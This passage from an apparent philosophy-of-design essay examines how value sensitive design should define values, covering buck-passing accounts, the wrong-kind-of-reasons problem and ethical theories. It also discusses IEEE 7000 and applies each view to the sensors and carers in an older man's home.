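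Treating values as preferences gives the simplest but least useful answers. Offered a choice, the man will pick green over white, and a carer of his own ethnic group over one from another. The team would record both choices in the same form. The daughter would choose 30 seconds over 60, but presumably also 10 over 30, so her choices would not even show that she had 30 in mind.

Klingefjord and colleagues' definition works best for the 30-second alarm. The daughter wants speed only to keep her father safe, so the number is instrumental and doesn't count as a value. The casing is harder to classify than it looks, because their definition allows a value to rest on something a person finds beautiful. As under Schwartz's definition, the answer depends on whether the man cares about beauty more widely.

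His refusal of carers from another ethnic group would probably change during the interview. The chatbot would treat it as a rule and ask what good thing the rule protects. He might say that he wants to feel at ease with whoever washes him, which the team could address without discriminating. But the definition doesn't guarantee this. If he insists that keeping to his own kind is part of living well, his criterion is not merely instrumental, so it counts as a value. Other participants could still judge a different value wiser, so the protection comes from their votes rather than the definition.

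None of the three definitions would lead the team to the night carers. The carers have surely made choices about their privacy before, so they have values in Klingefjord and colleagues' sense, but the team would learn of those values only by interviewing the carers. An AI assistant reviewing the plans might raise the carers' privacy unprompted. Huang and colleagues would then record privacy as the assistant's value, and the list would still include none of the carers' own values.

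## Values as what people have reason to value

If a value is whatever people consider important in life, keeping other ethnic groups at a distance is a value for anyone who considers it important. Van de Poel points out that people can consider something important even if it isn't morally valuable. He suggests that values are what people have reason to value, whether or not they actually value it.

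### The discrimination objection

Van de Poel accepts VSD's current definition as a broad characterisation, and raises discrimination only as a caution. A critic could turn his example into a full objection:

1. According to the broad definition, whatever people consider important in life is a value.
2. Some people consider it important to treat others differently because of their gender, race or age.
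3. So, according to the broad definition, discrimination is a value.
4. Discrimination is not morally valuable.
5. A definition of values for design should pick out what is worth building into technology.
6. So the broad definition is the wrong one for design.

Steps 3 and 4 are compatible, since some people hold discrimination as a value and have no good reason to. The objection therefore depends on step 5. Van de Poel comes close to stating this step when he says that a normative notion of value seems to be what motivates design for values. This is plausible, since designers who protect privacy usually think that people are entitled to it, and would still think so if nobody mentioned privacy in an interview.

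Friedman and Hendry could reject step 5 by replying that a team uses their definition to work out what to find out, and decides afterwards, with a focus on ethics, what to build. The team does need to know about the prejudice, because if it leaves an older man's hostility to some carers off its list, it may send one of them to his house unprepared.

This reply justifies using the broad definition in interviews and surveys, but VSD also needs a normative notion of value for deciding what to build, like the one behind Friedman's remark about slavery. VSD's definition does not supply one.

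The broad definition also has trouble with things that people have reason to value but don't. Van de Poel notes that stakeholders may not recognize some normative values. People who worked with asbestos before anyone told them about the danger had good reason to want masks, but they didn't ask for them, and more careful interviews would not have revealed the need.

### Fitting attitudes and buck-passing

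The philosophical idea behind Van de Poel's normative notion of value goes back at least to Franz Brentano in 1889. It is easiest to see with a word like "admirable". A person is admirable if she merits admiration, even if nobody admires her, and a crook with thousands of admirers may not be admirable at all. Fitting-attitude theorists explain value in general in the same way:

> Something is valuable if and only if, and because, it merits a favourable response.

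The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* places this view between two others. G. E. Moore thought that nobody could explain goodness in other terms. Subjectivists explain it by how people would in fact respond, for instance if they knew all the relevant facts. Fitting-attitude theorists also explain value by people's responses, but they mean the responses a thing merits, and deciding what it merits usually takes a judgement that no survey could replace. On this view, privacy is valuable because it merits respect and protection, and it would still merit them in an office where everyone had stopped caring about it.

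The best-known recent version is T. M. Scanlon's buck-passing account, from 1998:

> Something is valuable if and only if it has other properties that give people reasons to respond to it favourably.

Privacy, for example, lets a woman tell her doctor how much she drinks without her employer finding out, and it lets a couple quarrel without an audience. These are reasons to protect privacy. On Scanlon's "buck-passing" account, to call privacy valuable is to say that it has other properties, like these, that give us such reasons. Its being valuable is not an additional reason.

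Some philosophers think that value does provide a reason, though one that adds no weight to the others. But designers would still benefit from following the strict version, on which value itself provides no reason, and naming the underlying reasons instead. Suppose an engineer asks why a sensor should process its pictures inside the house. She would learn very little from the answer "because privacy is valuable". If the answer is "because otherwise the resident's daughter will see him in the bath", she knows what to prevent and might find a cheaper solution, such as not monitoring the bathroom.

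Scanlon adds that understanding a thing's value often involves knowing how to value it. People value a piece of music by listening to it and a friendship by being loyal. They respect privacy by knocking or looking away, not by producing as much of it as possible. A man locked alone in a cellar has plenty of privacy, so a team would be making a mistake if it scored designs only by how much privacy they provide.

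Van de Poel defines values as properties of things that correspond to reasons for a positive response, and he turns this definition into a test for designers. The designer asks whether having a certain property, in a certain context, counts in favour of responding positively to the thing, even if other considerations outweigh it. Being safe counts in a car's favour and being dangerous does not. For being red, his answer is "Probably not", though it could be different for a fire engine, which other drivers need to see coming. The test is quick, but it works only for designers who can already recognise a good reason.

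### The wrong kind of reason

Suppose a demon will punish everybody who does not admire him. His readiness to punish them is one of his properties, and it gives them a strong reason to admire him, so by Scanlon's formula he would seem to be valuable, even though he is not. *The Strike of the Demon* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 2004) adapts this case from one by Roger Crisp, in which the demon demands that somebody prefer a saucer of mud. Philosophers call the threat a reason of the wrong kind, because it gives people a reason to admire the demon without making him any better.

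Reasons against an attitude can also be of the wrong kind. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson imagine a rich friend who will stop being generous if he suspects envy. That is a good reason not to envy him, but it doesn't make his possessions any less enviable.

Employers can create the same problem. Suppose a delivery company tracks its drivers with an app and promotes those who endorse it. A driver has a reason to endorse the app, but the promotion does not make the app any good. If she only pretends to like it, an anonymous survey might reveal that. But faking enthusiasm for years is tiring, so she may talk herself into really liking it. Her survey answer would then be honest but still rest on the wrong kind of reason. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes the general point that attaching incentives to a desire does not show that its object is desirable.

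The philosophers Derek Parfit and Allan Gibbard deny that such incentives are reasons for the attitude. In their view, the driver has reason to want to like the app, or to try to like it, but no reason to like it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen are not convinced, and ask why good effects can be reasons to act but not reasons to have an attitude. They add that even if Parfit and Gibbard were right, the problem would remain in another form, because someone would still have to say which considerations are reasons for liking the app and which are only reasons for wanting to like it.

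Parfit also distinguishes reasons that come from the object of an attitude from reasons that come from having the attitude. The promotion would be the wrong kind of reason because it depends on endorsing the app. But any fact about an attitude can be restated as a fact about its object, such as that the app is one whose supporters get promoted. A defender could exclude such artificial restatements by counting only genuine properties of the object. However, the demon's readiness to punish people is a genuine property of the demon. The company could also program the app to give bonus points to drivers who praise it, which would make the reward a genuine feature of the app.

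Another proposal is to ask what people would have reason to favour if nobody were threatening or rewarding them. This deals with both the demon and the promotion. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object that an attitude can be worth having for its own sake. Someone might think that only states of mind are valuable in themselves, so that admiring a landscape is good in itself but the landscape is not. That person would have a reason to admire the landscape without any threat or reward, but it would still be the wrong kind of reason. The objection seems sound, but it has little bearing on design, and the company could learn a lot by asking its drivers what they would think of the app if nothing depended on their answers.

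Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen are most attracted to the idea that the right kind of reason has a dual role, in that it must both justify the attitude and be what the person favours the thing for. The driver might favour the app for getting her home by six, but she would hardly favour it for the promotion, even if the promotion is why she tries to like it. They admit that this proposal seems to fail in special cases, and that working around them makes the analysis less general.

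McHugh and Way, in *Fittingness First*, avoid the problem by treating fittingness as more basic than reasons. On their view, the demon does not merit admiration, whatever reasons people have to admire him. The drawback is that "merits" then can't be explained in terms of reasons, and some philosophers say they don't understand it well enough to treat it as basic. This approach also wouldn't help a manager and a union that disagreed about whether the app merits endorsement.

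Philosophers have found the distinction between the right and wrong kinds of reasons useful, though they don't agree on how to draw it. Gertken and Kiesewetter report in *The right and the wrong kind of reasons* that it began in discussions of buck-passing and has since spread to debates about other kinds of response.

### Valuing something and its being valuable

People can value things that are not valuable and fail to value things that are. In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) describes valuing as a combination of attitudes and dispositions with at least four parts. For example, a nurse who values her patients' privacy believes that privacy is valuable, gets angry when a colleague reads a patient's letter aloud, feels that her anger is justified, and treats a closed door as a reason to knock.

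Another nurse might agree that privacy is valuable but feel nothing about the letter and never knock. She believes privacy is valuable without valuing it. This is not necessarily irrational, because people can recognise the value of many more things than they have the time or energy to care about. For example, few people who think the Icelandic sagas are valuable care much about them.

VSD's phrase "consider important" could describe both a nurse who would mind a camera and one who wouldn't. If the design team uses a questionnaire to ask only whether privacy is important, both nurses will probably say yes, and the team won't learn which of them would mind. To find out, the team would need to ask what makes them angry, or watch what they do at a closed door.

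Scheffler told the interviewer Richard Marshall that he had not tried to say what value is, and that his account is compatible with a range of views about it. His account therefore does not compete with Scanlon's, which explains normative values. Scheffler explains held values, though his account is more demanding than VSD's definition.

Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, argues that the first part of Scheffler's account, the belief that a thing is valuable, is unnecessary for valuing it. In Kubala's example, Rafael thinks professional sport is a waste of time, but starts watching matches in pubs while living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship. When Spain scores against Germany in the final, he is frustrated and feels that his frustration is appropriate. He still says that following football is not worthwhile. He could go on watching after the tournament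 ends, so he need not value only its excitement. Kubala concludes that Rafael values football without believing it valuable, and says the same of people who love a trashy television show.

An objector who says that Rafael must secretly believe that football is valuable does not explain much, because, as Kubala points out, the only evidence for this belief would be his feelings and behaviour. If Kubala is right, a team that asks people what is worthwhile will miss some of what they value. But the team should not count every habit as a value. The man who scrolls through videos at night but wishes he were asleep does not regard his craving as appropriate, so he does not meet the third part of Scheffler's account.

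If valuing a thing includes believing that it is valuable, as Scheffler holds in the first part of his account, then defining the valuable as what merits valuing is circular. W. D. Ross made a similar objection about admiration in 1939. A. C. Ewing replied that people admire a thing for its particular qualities, such as the courage of an act, and need not think that it is good. Kubala's examples support Ewing. A designer can also avoid the circularity by replacing "valuing" with particular responses, such as protecting or respecting.

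### When a technology embodies a value

VSD assumes that designers can build values into things. People who doubt this often quote the American gun lobby's slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. They hold that technology is neutral and only its uses are good or bad. Van de Poel and Kroes (2014), in *Can Technology Embody Values?*, argue that some technologies are not neutral.

Van de Poel and Kroes distinguish instrumental value, which a thing such as a knife has as a means, from final value, which a thing has for its own sake. They also distinguish intrinsic value, which a thing has on its own, from extrinsic value, which depends on its relation to something else. They think that a sea dike can have value that is both final and extrinsic. A knife's function is to cut, which is separate from what the cutting is good for. A dike's function is to protect people from flooding, which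 is hard to separate from the value of safety. The dike's value is extrinsic because it depends on there being people behind the dike.

In their account, an artefact embodies a value if its designers designed it for that value and its proper use serves the value because of that design. There must be reason to favour the value, and that reason must come from the artefact itself. As Miller explains in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, a rare stamp is valuable, but its rarity does not make it embody value, because rarity is not a physical property of the stamp.

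Van de Poel and Kroes also distinguish three kinds of value in a design. The intended value is what the designers aim for, the embodied value is what they succeed in designing into the artefact, and the realised value is what results from actual use. Suppose a team designs a bedroom sensor to protect privacy. If a fault sends its data to the neighbours, the team intended privacy but the sensor does not embody it. If the sensor works but a carer leaves the readings open on a kitchen tablet, the sensor embodies privacy, but that value is not realised in use.

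Whether a technology embodies a value can depend on how value is defined. According to a famous and disputed story, the planner Robert Moses built low bridges over the Long Island parkways to keep out buses and the Black New Yorkers who relied on them. If the story is true, the bridges served something Moses considered important, and someone who defines values as held values could say that they embodied one of his. On a normative definition, exclusion is not a value, so the bridges could at most embody a disvalue. An app that let clients filter carers by ethnicity would be a similar case.

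Pitt (2014), in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"*, argues that artefacts do not embody values in any interesting sense. He asks where anyone could point to a value on a bridge's blueprint. Many people make decisions about a bridge, each with their own values, so he sees no principled way to single out Robert Moses's. Pitt defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates action. Miller replies that this definition risks settling in advance whether artefacts can embody values, because a bridge can hardly contain an endorsement. That seems right, and a definition in terms of reasons avoids this problem.

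Pitt's question about whose purpose counts is harder to answer. Miller suggests that an artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, the function requires certain physical features, and those features have no other reasonable justification. One of Miller's examples is a city bench with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down. But the bars might also help an older woman to stand up. If so, we could not use the principle to determine what the bench embodies.

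Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, objects that accounts based on designers' intentions make it hard to know which values an artefact embodies and do not allow those values to change. Klenk looks instead at which actions an artefact makes more likely in the circumstances. The appeal of this approach is clear in the case of a camera that films carers without anyone having planned it. Nobody designed the camera to invade the carers' privacy, so on Van de Poel and Kroes's account it does not embody a disvalue. Van de Poel and Kroes could still say that it fails to embody privacy, and that its designers ought to redesign it once they know about the problem.

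### Which reasons, and who judges them?

Scanlon explains what it is for something to be valuable, but not which reasons are good ones. A man who refuses carers from another ethnic group could accept Scanlon's formula and still insist that his comfort is a reason. To answer him, a team has to argue about justice, which the formula doesn't cover. An ethical theory might help, but the team would have to choose one.

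Van de Poel thinks designers might agree on what counts as a proper argument about value, though he does not expect them to agree about which things are valuable. For example, a team might agree that "the client is paying us" is a reason to do what the client wants, but not a reason to think it is valuable. Such agreement would rule out some bad arguments, though plenty of honest disagreement would remain.

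Van de Poel also considers five sources of values for a design team and finds each unsatisfactory alone. Designers have biases and blind spots. Stakeholders disagree, and moral theories conflict. An official list, such as the one by the European Union's expert group on AI, may reflect a real consensus, but a consensus can be wrong, and the list may be too general for a particular product. An AI system that learned values from people would need some way to tell which values matter, and it could also unlearn them. Van de Poel thinks combining the five would partly solve the problem. That is sensible advice, but somebody still has to decide what to do when the designers, the residents and the official list conflict.

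Defining values strictly, as what people have reason to value, gives a lot of power to whoever judges the reasons. If a woman says that her morning prayers are important to her, the broad definition counts them as one of her values, but the strict definition allows someone else to tell her that she has no good reason to value them. That person will often be a designer with a deadline, who could easily mistake an unfamiliar reason for a bad one.

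Some reasons also belong only to particular people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a choice between saving a friend and saving a stranger from drowning. It seems fitting to prefer that the friend survives, but neither rescue is better than the other. Similarly, a daughter has special reason to care about her father's alarm, but his safety is not more valuable than his neighbour's. A team that hears only from her should not let her father's alarm delay everybody else's.

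### A broad definition with a precise form

The buck-passing account does not limit the kinds of thing that can be valuable. Friendship, clean air, an elegant proof and a quiet hinge could all qualify, and few of them have much to do with morality. This definition is therefore much broader than Friedman's 1997 focus on welfare and justice. Unlike the 2006 definition, it excludes things that people consider important without good reason and includes things that people have reason to value but nobody has considered.

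The definition also states exactly what must be true for something to be valuable. If a law defines theft as taking someone's property without permission and meaning to keep it, jurors know what they have to find out, even if the evidence leaves them unsure. Likewise, two designers who disagree about whether a colour is valuable know that the question is whether it gives anyone a reason to favour it. VSD's "focus on ethics and morality" does not specify what they disagree about. At least one robotics study has adopted Scanlon's definition.

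A precise formula can still give imprecise answers. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen ask what makes a response favourable. Admiring something is favourable and reflecting on it is not, but it is hard to say why, and there may be no sharp line. Reasons also vary in strength, and the formula sets no minimum, so a very slight pleasure might count as a value.

Ludwig Wittgenstein made a harsher complaint in 1949 about Ewing's version, which he took to define good as what it is right to admire. He thought all three concepts were vague, and compared the definition to making a soft ball "out of three pieces of mud". Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that learning how the three fit together is still informative. They are right, but a team that wants to decide whether each of its interview notes describes a value will need more than the formula.

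### Reasons in the older man's home

The table separates what people in the older man's home value from what they have reason to value.

| Case | Does anyone value it, as far as the team knows? | Is there good reason to value it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Undisturbed morning tea | The man does | Yes |
| 2. Only his doctor knows when he gets up | The man does | Yes, though other reasons might outweigh it |
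| 3. No carers of another ethnicity | The man does | No |
| 4. An alarm within 30 seconds | The daughter does | Yes for a fast alarm, but perhaps not for 30 seconds exactly |
| 5. Privacy for the night carers | Nobody has said so | Yes |
| 6. A green casing | The man has only a preference | Not much |

Van de Poel's definition is most useful in the case of the man who refuses carers from another ethnic group. He may well value having no such carers in Scheffler's full sense, with strong feelings that he thinks are justified. It is still not valuable, because a carer's ethnicity gives him no good reason to turn her away. If he threatened to stop washing unless the service gave in, the service would have a reason to accept his demand, but it would be the wrong kind of reason, as with the demon's threat. The team can instead record his wish to feel at ease, which he has good reason for.

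The night carers' privacy is valuable even though nobody has mentioned the camera, so the team can write it down straight away. Under the 2006 definition, the team could do so only if somebody considered that privacy important. The team should still talk to the carers, who may know reasons it has missed. For instance, some might want a camera in the hallway as protection against false accusations.

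Drinking his tea undisturbed is valuable because it gives him pleasure and a calm start to the day. Nobody else has to want the tea, but the carers have reason to leave him in peace while he drinks it. He also has good reason to want only his doctor to know when he gets up, since the times could reveal that he is ill or sleeping badly. If he had a fall, the carers' need to know might outweigh his privacy for a while, but his privacy would be no less valuable.

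The alarm is valuable as a means, because a fast alarm could save the man's life. Fitting-attitude theorists can count this as instrumental value, so a team that wants to exclude means from its list of values has to add that restriction itself.

The green casing resembles Van de Poel's red car, and its colour probably does not count in its favour. But the man would enjoy looking at it, which is a reason to give him the colour he wants if it costs nothing. The team could say that the value is his enjoyment and that green is one way of providing it. Others could reply that so slight a reason is not worth calling a value, and Scanlon's formula does not determine who is right.

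## Using an ethical theory to tell values from wishes

If values are defined by reasons, someone has to judge which reasons are good. Several critics of value sensitive design (VSD) think a design team needs an ethical theory to do so, because without one the team cannot distinguish what it owes people from what they would merely like.

### Two complaints about VSD

Albrechtslund (2007), in *Ethics and technology design*, asked whether designers could use VSD to put the ethics of Nazi Germany into practice. Albrechtslund did not think anyone intended this, but worried that VSD draws on ethical theory without specifying which theories or values, so that in principle it looks like a "neutral" tool for any of them. The remark takes up one paragraph of an article mostly about the gap between how designers expect people to use a technology and how people actually use it.

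In 2010 Noëmi Manders-Huits made a different complaint, that VSD has no method for separating "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes, and whims". *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments* (Jacobs and Huldtgren, 2018) takes up this complaint. Suppose the residents of a care home ask for privacy, quieter corridors and a television in the lift. A VSD team would probably guess that privacy is a moral value and the television is not, but it would have no principled way to show it.

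The two complaints need different remedies. Manders-Huits's team means well but has a muddled list, so almost any serious moral theory might help. Albrechtslund's Nazi designers already have an ethics, so telling them to adopt a theory would help only if they adopted a good one. In *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2022) recall that Adolf Eichmann, on trial in Jerusalem for his part in the Holocaust, said he felt no guilt because he had acted on Kantian principles. They think he erred by never considering what would happen if everyone applied his principle.

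### The naturalistic fallacy

Jacobs and Huldtgren also object to how VSD researchers use the claim that people everywhere hold certain values. They take no position on whether the claim is true. Their worry is that designers will reason like this:

1. Studies in psychology and anthropology show that people everywhere value a certain thing.
2. So designers ought to protect it.

The fact that people value something does not show that designers should support it. If surveys found that people everywhere valued revenge, designers would not be obliged to help them take it. Jacobs and Huldtgren call this faulty inference the naturalistic fallacy. (G. E. Moore coined the name for a slightly different mistake, defining goodness as some other property, such as pleasantness.) Van de Poel sees the same fallacy in relying on an official list of values.

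Friedman and colleagues knew about this gap and warned in their 2006 chapter that facts alone do not entail values. The claim that people everywhere hold certain values is empirical and may be false, but making it is not a fallacy. They would commit the fallacy only if they inferred from that claim, with no further premise, that designers should protect those values. Jacobs and Huldtgren attribute to them the view that universal agreement can give designers normative direction, but quote no passage in which they make this inference. Jacobs and Huldtgren say more cautiously that some versions of VSD "run the risk" of making it.

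VSD had also stopped taking a definite position on universal values by 2019, as *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* notes, so the objection now applies to it much less.

A team can still make this mistake despite a warning in a book chapter. It seems most likely in an ordinary project, where the team finds that most residents want a camera in the hall and concludes that it should install one. The team could fix the argument by adding a premise, such as "designers ought to give people what they consider important, unless this wrongs somebody". That premise is a moral claim that the team should be ready to defend, but it is far less than an ethical theory. The objection therefore shows that VSD needs some moral premises. Whether it also needs a theory depends on how hard the team finds it to decide what counts as wronging somebody.

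### Top-down, case-based and mid-level theories

Jacobs and Huldtgren expect this trouble to be considerable. They want a theory that can justify a team's priorities and show outsiders what the team believes, and they compare three possible starting points for such a theory.

Top-down theories start from a general principle, such as maximising welfare, or Kant's rule that people should act only on maxims they could will to be universal laws. Such principles are often too abstract to determine what to do. A team that wants to maximise welfare still has to work out whether to keep a hall camera's recordings for a day or a month.

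Case-based reasoning compares new cases with particular cases that people have already settled. Most people agree, for example, that a landlord may not put a camera in a tenant's bathroom, so a team could ask how closely a motion sensor in the bathroom resembles one. Like the camera, the sensor reveals when somebody is washing, but it takes no pictures. Jacobs and Huldtgren object that the cases cannot show which of these facts matters. The team needs a moral norm that connects the cases to decide that, and case-based reasoning tends to leave the norm unstated.

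Mid-level theories start from a few principles for a particular field, such as respect for autonomy in medicine. Each principle binds people unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger obligation. The team then specifies the principle by spelling out who must do what, when and how. For instance, "respect autonomy" might become "ask the resident before switching on the camera, and ask again every month". If two specified principles conflict, the team weighs them against each other.

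Jacobs and Huldtgren prefer mid-level theories, partly because people who disagree about the foundations of ethics can often agree on the principles in them. A utilitarian and a Kantian may both want researchers to respect the autonomy of the people they study, though for different reasons. Once specified, these principles are also concrete enough to act on.

They quote the philosopher James Sterba, who goes further and says that the most defensible versions of the traditional theories "no longer differ in the practical requirements they endorse". This is surely too strong. If secretly filming carers prevented enough injuries, a utilitarian might allow it, but a Kantian probably would not. People can also agree on the word "autonomy" but disagree once they specify what it means. Still, even partial agreement weakens Friedman and Hendry's argument that moral theorists disagree too much for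 VSD to commit to an ethical theory.

Jacobs and Huldtgren set three requirements for a suitable theory. It should explain what morality is for and how principles relate to rights and obligations, supply grounds for moral claims and for ranking values, and be simple enough for a design team to use without expertise in ethics. The first and last requirements are in tension because philosophers' best explanations of the purpose of morality are not simple.

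They name three candidates:

- **Principlism**, from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's work on medical ethics, has four principles: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice.
- **The capability approach** judges an arrangement by what it leaves people able to do and be.
- **Martin Peterson's geometric account** has five principles for technology, and decides which one applies to a new case by how similar the case is to a typical case for each. It therefore borrows a good deal from case-based reasoning.

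Jacobs and Huldtgren say that all three meet their requirements, and leave the choice between them to further debate.

They concede that people can rank, specify and balance mid-level principles very differently in the same case, and that it is unclear how to justify a decision when principles conflict. This is awkward because help with trade-offs was one of the main reasons for adopting a theory. A team with two conflicting principles may have little more guidance than a team with two conflicting items from the VSD list.

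Principlism would not neatly separate values from wishes either. Respect for autonomy gives a team some reason to take almost any wish seriously, including the one for a television in the lift. But the principles can show the reasons for and against granting each wish, which may be more useful than deciding whether it counts as a value.

### Who chooses the theory?

Critics who think VSD needs an ethical theory have not agreed on one. Van Wynsberghe's version for care robots uses care ethics. According to *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design*, it groups all care values under attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. Jacobs's later *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* bases its method on the capability approach. Reijers and Gordijn, in *Moving from value sensitive design to virtuous practice design* (2019), start from virtue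 ethics and drop values as the central notion. Van de Poel doubts that choosing a theory would settle moral disagreements, but he accepts that a theory can help a team understand a particular value.

Whoever chooses the theory also gains power. Jacobs and Huldtgren would leave the choice to VSD practitioners. *Ethics and Values in Design*, a review of the field, therefore classifies their proposal as giving designers high agency, and notes that they advance no particular theory themselves. A resident who has never heard of principlism can hardly dispute how the team has balanced its principles. An unscrupulous team could also pick whichever theory supports the client's plans. Jacobs and Huldtgren offer some protection against this by advising the team to announce its moral principles at the start of the project and keep to them.

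In *Bringing Discourse Ethics to Value Sensitive Design*, Yetim (2011) proposes that participants themselves deliberate about conflicting values, norms and goals. In discourse ethics, developed largely by Jürgen Habermas, a norm is judged by whether everyone it affects could accept it in a fair discussion. This would take some power away from the expert, but carers may say little about a camera when the manager who wants to install it is present.

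The objection about power is a good reason to let stakeholders challenge the theory, but a weak reason to do without one. Designers who follow no theory still decide which wishes to grant, and they are harder to argue with because they have not said how they decide.

### What 71 students found with three theories

Bednar and Spiekermann tested what ethical theories add when people look for values in a technology. Their participants were 71 students in a master's programme in information systems in Vienna, aged about 24 on average. In the first semester, 24 students analysed a smart teddy bear for children and 12 analysed an app for bike couriers, both fictitious. In a later semester, the other 35 worked in pairs on a real telemedicine platform, where a doctor sees patients by video and refers them to specialists.

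The students first had about six hours of teaching on utilitarianism, virtue ethics and deontology. They then answered a question based on each theory, always in that order:

1. What consequences could widespread use of the technology have for the people it affects?
2. Which virtues or vices could it encourage in them?
3. Which of your personal maxims, among those you would want as universal laws, would it foster or harm?

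The students named the value or virtue at stake in each effect they described. They came up with 1,471 ideas. Two coders linked 1,264 of these to values or virtues and sorted them into 113 types. In the table, intrinsic values are good for their own sake, such as health, and instrumental values are means, such as ease of use.

| Theory | Ideas | Different values and virtues | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|
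| Utilitarianism | 583 | 78 | Instrumental values (47.3%), just ahead of intrinsic ones (46.7%) |
| Virtue ethics | 386 | 79 | Virtues (66.3%) |
| Deontology | 295 | 74 | Intrinsic values (56.9%) |

The utilitarian question produced the most ideas and worked best for identifying economic and technical values, but the answers favoured familiar values such as health and privacy and mostly overlooked people's characters. Answers to the virtue question covered 44 of the 47 virtues. Some students worried, for example, that a child who always had the teddy bear for company might become less courageous. Answers to the deontological question included freedom and equality, which were often missing from answers to the other two. More than half the participants also mentioned privacy in response to this question, and Bednar and Spiekermann suspect that some were repeating what everybody says.

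About half the ideas under each theory concerned individuals, and only 10.5% were purely social. Bednar and Spiekermann report just one environmental value, a greener city if couriers ride bikes instead of driving. (An appendix to their submitted manuscript also shows a quarter of the teddy-bear group mentioning environmental protection, so the students may have done slightly better than that.)

The study had no comparison group that looked for values without a theory, so it cannot show that the theories made the lists so varied. The students went well beyond the 11 themes that an earlier review had found in 84 documents on AI ethics, but they might have done so with an ordinary brainstorm. Some of the differences also come from the questions, since people asked about virtues will naturally name virtues. The order of the theories is less of a concern, because deontology, which came last and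 yielded the fewest ideas, also yielded the fewest in a pilot study where it came second.

More importantly, Bednar and Spiekermann's students used the theories to think of values, much as a VSD team uses its list. They rejected nothing, and "productivity, profit, money" was among the more popular answers to the utilitarian question. The study therefore didn't test the ability to tell moral values from wishes, which Manders-Huits found missing. A test of that ability would give people a mixed list of both and check whether those with a theory sorted it more consistently or with better arguments.

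### Value-based engineering and IEEE 7000

Engineers ask similar questions when they apply the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard on ethical values, which IEEE, a professional association of engineers, first published as IEEE 7000 in 2021. Value-based engineering is the design method built around the standard. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that developed the standard, so the study's support for combining the three theories comes from someone with a stake in the idea.

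Spiekermann and Winkler (2020), in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, define values both as a "conception" of the desirable, quoting Kluckhohn, and as "principles of the ought-to-be". The second definition relies on material value ethics, a theory that the German philosopher Max Scheler developed in the early twentieth century. In this theory, values exist whatever anyone thinks of them, and people become aware of them through feelings of attraction or repulsion. Privacy would therefore remain a value even if a chief executive considered it outdated.

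These two definitions are hard to reconcile. A conception exists only if somebody has it, whereas Scheler's values would exist even if nobody had noticed them. The second definition leads to the same conclusion about privacy as Scanlon's buck-passing account, but it relies on feelings rather than reasons, which makes disputes harder to settle. If the executive feels nothing about privacy and a customer feels strongly, the team can ask both for their reasons, but it has no obvious way to tell whose feelings are accurate.

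The IEEE 7000 standard takes a looser view of ethics. Spiekermann (2021), in *What to Expect From IEEE 7000*, explains that the standard helps developers make products compatible with the ethical values of the communities that use them. This seems closer to describing the values people hold, and it would not help much in a community with an ugly prejudice.

IEEE 7000 defines more precisely how values relate to the parts of a system. A core value is one the team identifies as central in the context. A value demonstrator is something that shows the core value in practice, or undermines it. A value disposition is a feature of the system that helps or hinders a value. On the telemedicine platform, for instance, the chief executive chose equality as a core value. One demonstrator was that uninsured patients could use the service, and one possible disposition was a screen that did not show doctors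 whether a patient had insurance.

The method combines theory with stakeholder work from the start. A broad group of stakeholders answers the questions about consequences, character and duty, and a fourth question if the local culture has its own philosophical or spiritual tradition. The telemedicine company's business plan had anticipated 12 values. Stakeholder representatives came up with 467 positive and negative effects on values, which a value expert spent several days naming and grouping into 14 core values. One person worried that patients might lie over video to get a sick note and mentioned accountability, to which the expert added honesty.

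Spiekermann and Winkler describe two further steps. The team draws on the law and philosophical literature to fill gaps in each group of values. Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the groups using seven criteria. Under these criteria, the organisation must, among other things, not use people merely as a means and must preserve the environment as far as possible. The three questions had elicited few environmental concerns in the Vienna study.

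The theories therefore serve different purposes at different stages. During elicitation, they prompt ideas and do not rule out any wish. During ranking, the Kantian rule against using people merely as a means can count against a wish, which is closer to what Manders-Huits was asking for. A team can combine several theories while collecting ideas, but it may have to choose between them if a plan would benefit many people by using a few. To resolve such conflicts, Spiekermann and Winkler still rely on one disputed theory, Scheler's view that values have a natural order in which deeper and more lasting ones rank higher.

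The value expert also has a lot of influence. Spiekermann and Winkler tell the expert to trust their own judgement about which values are core. They advise against relying only on how often people mention a value, because an essential one may come up rarely. They also recommend that the expert check the result with stakeholder representatives afterwards, which is a sensible safeguard provided the stakeholders feel able to object.

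### Three questions about the older man's home

The table shows what a team might write down if it asked about consequences, character and duty in each case.

| Case | Consequences | Character | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Undisturbed morning tea | A daily pleasure | Carers may learn consideration | Respect for his routine |
| 2. Only his doctor knows when he gets up | Less embarrassment, but perhaps slower help | Discretion | Respect for his privacy |
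| 3. No carers of another ethnicity | His comfort, against the carers' humiliation and lost work | Encourages prejudice | Equal treatment |
| 4. An alarm within 30 seconds | Quicker help, but more false alarms | The daughter may grow more anxious | Protecting his life |
| 5. Filming the night carers | Lost privacy, but evidence if something goes wrong | Distrust | Not using the carers merely as a means |
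| 6. A green casing | A slight pleasure | Nothing much | Nothing much |

The green casing remains a wish, since only the first question gives any reason to grant it. How the morning tea is classified depends on the theory. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* gives morning tea as an example of a non-moral value, and would let such values count only as factors in a trade-off, because moral values override them. A utilitarian would not separate moral from non-moral values in this way, since the man's pleasure is part of his welfare. If the carers ignored his request every morning, a Kantian could reasonably object that this was disrespectful.

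His wish that only his doctor should know when he gets up involves privacy, which is a moral value under any of the three theories. The theories may differ on exceptions. A utilitarian would tell the carers if doing so prevented enough harm, while a Kantian might insist on asking him first.

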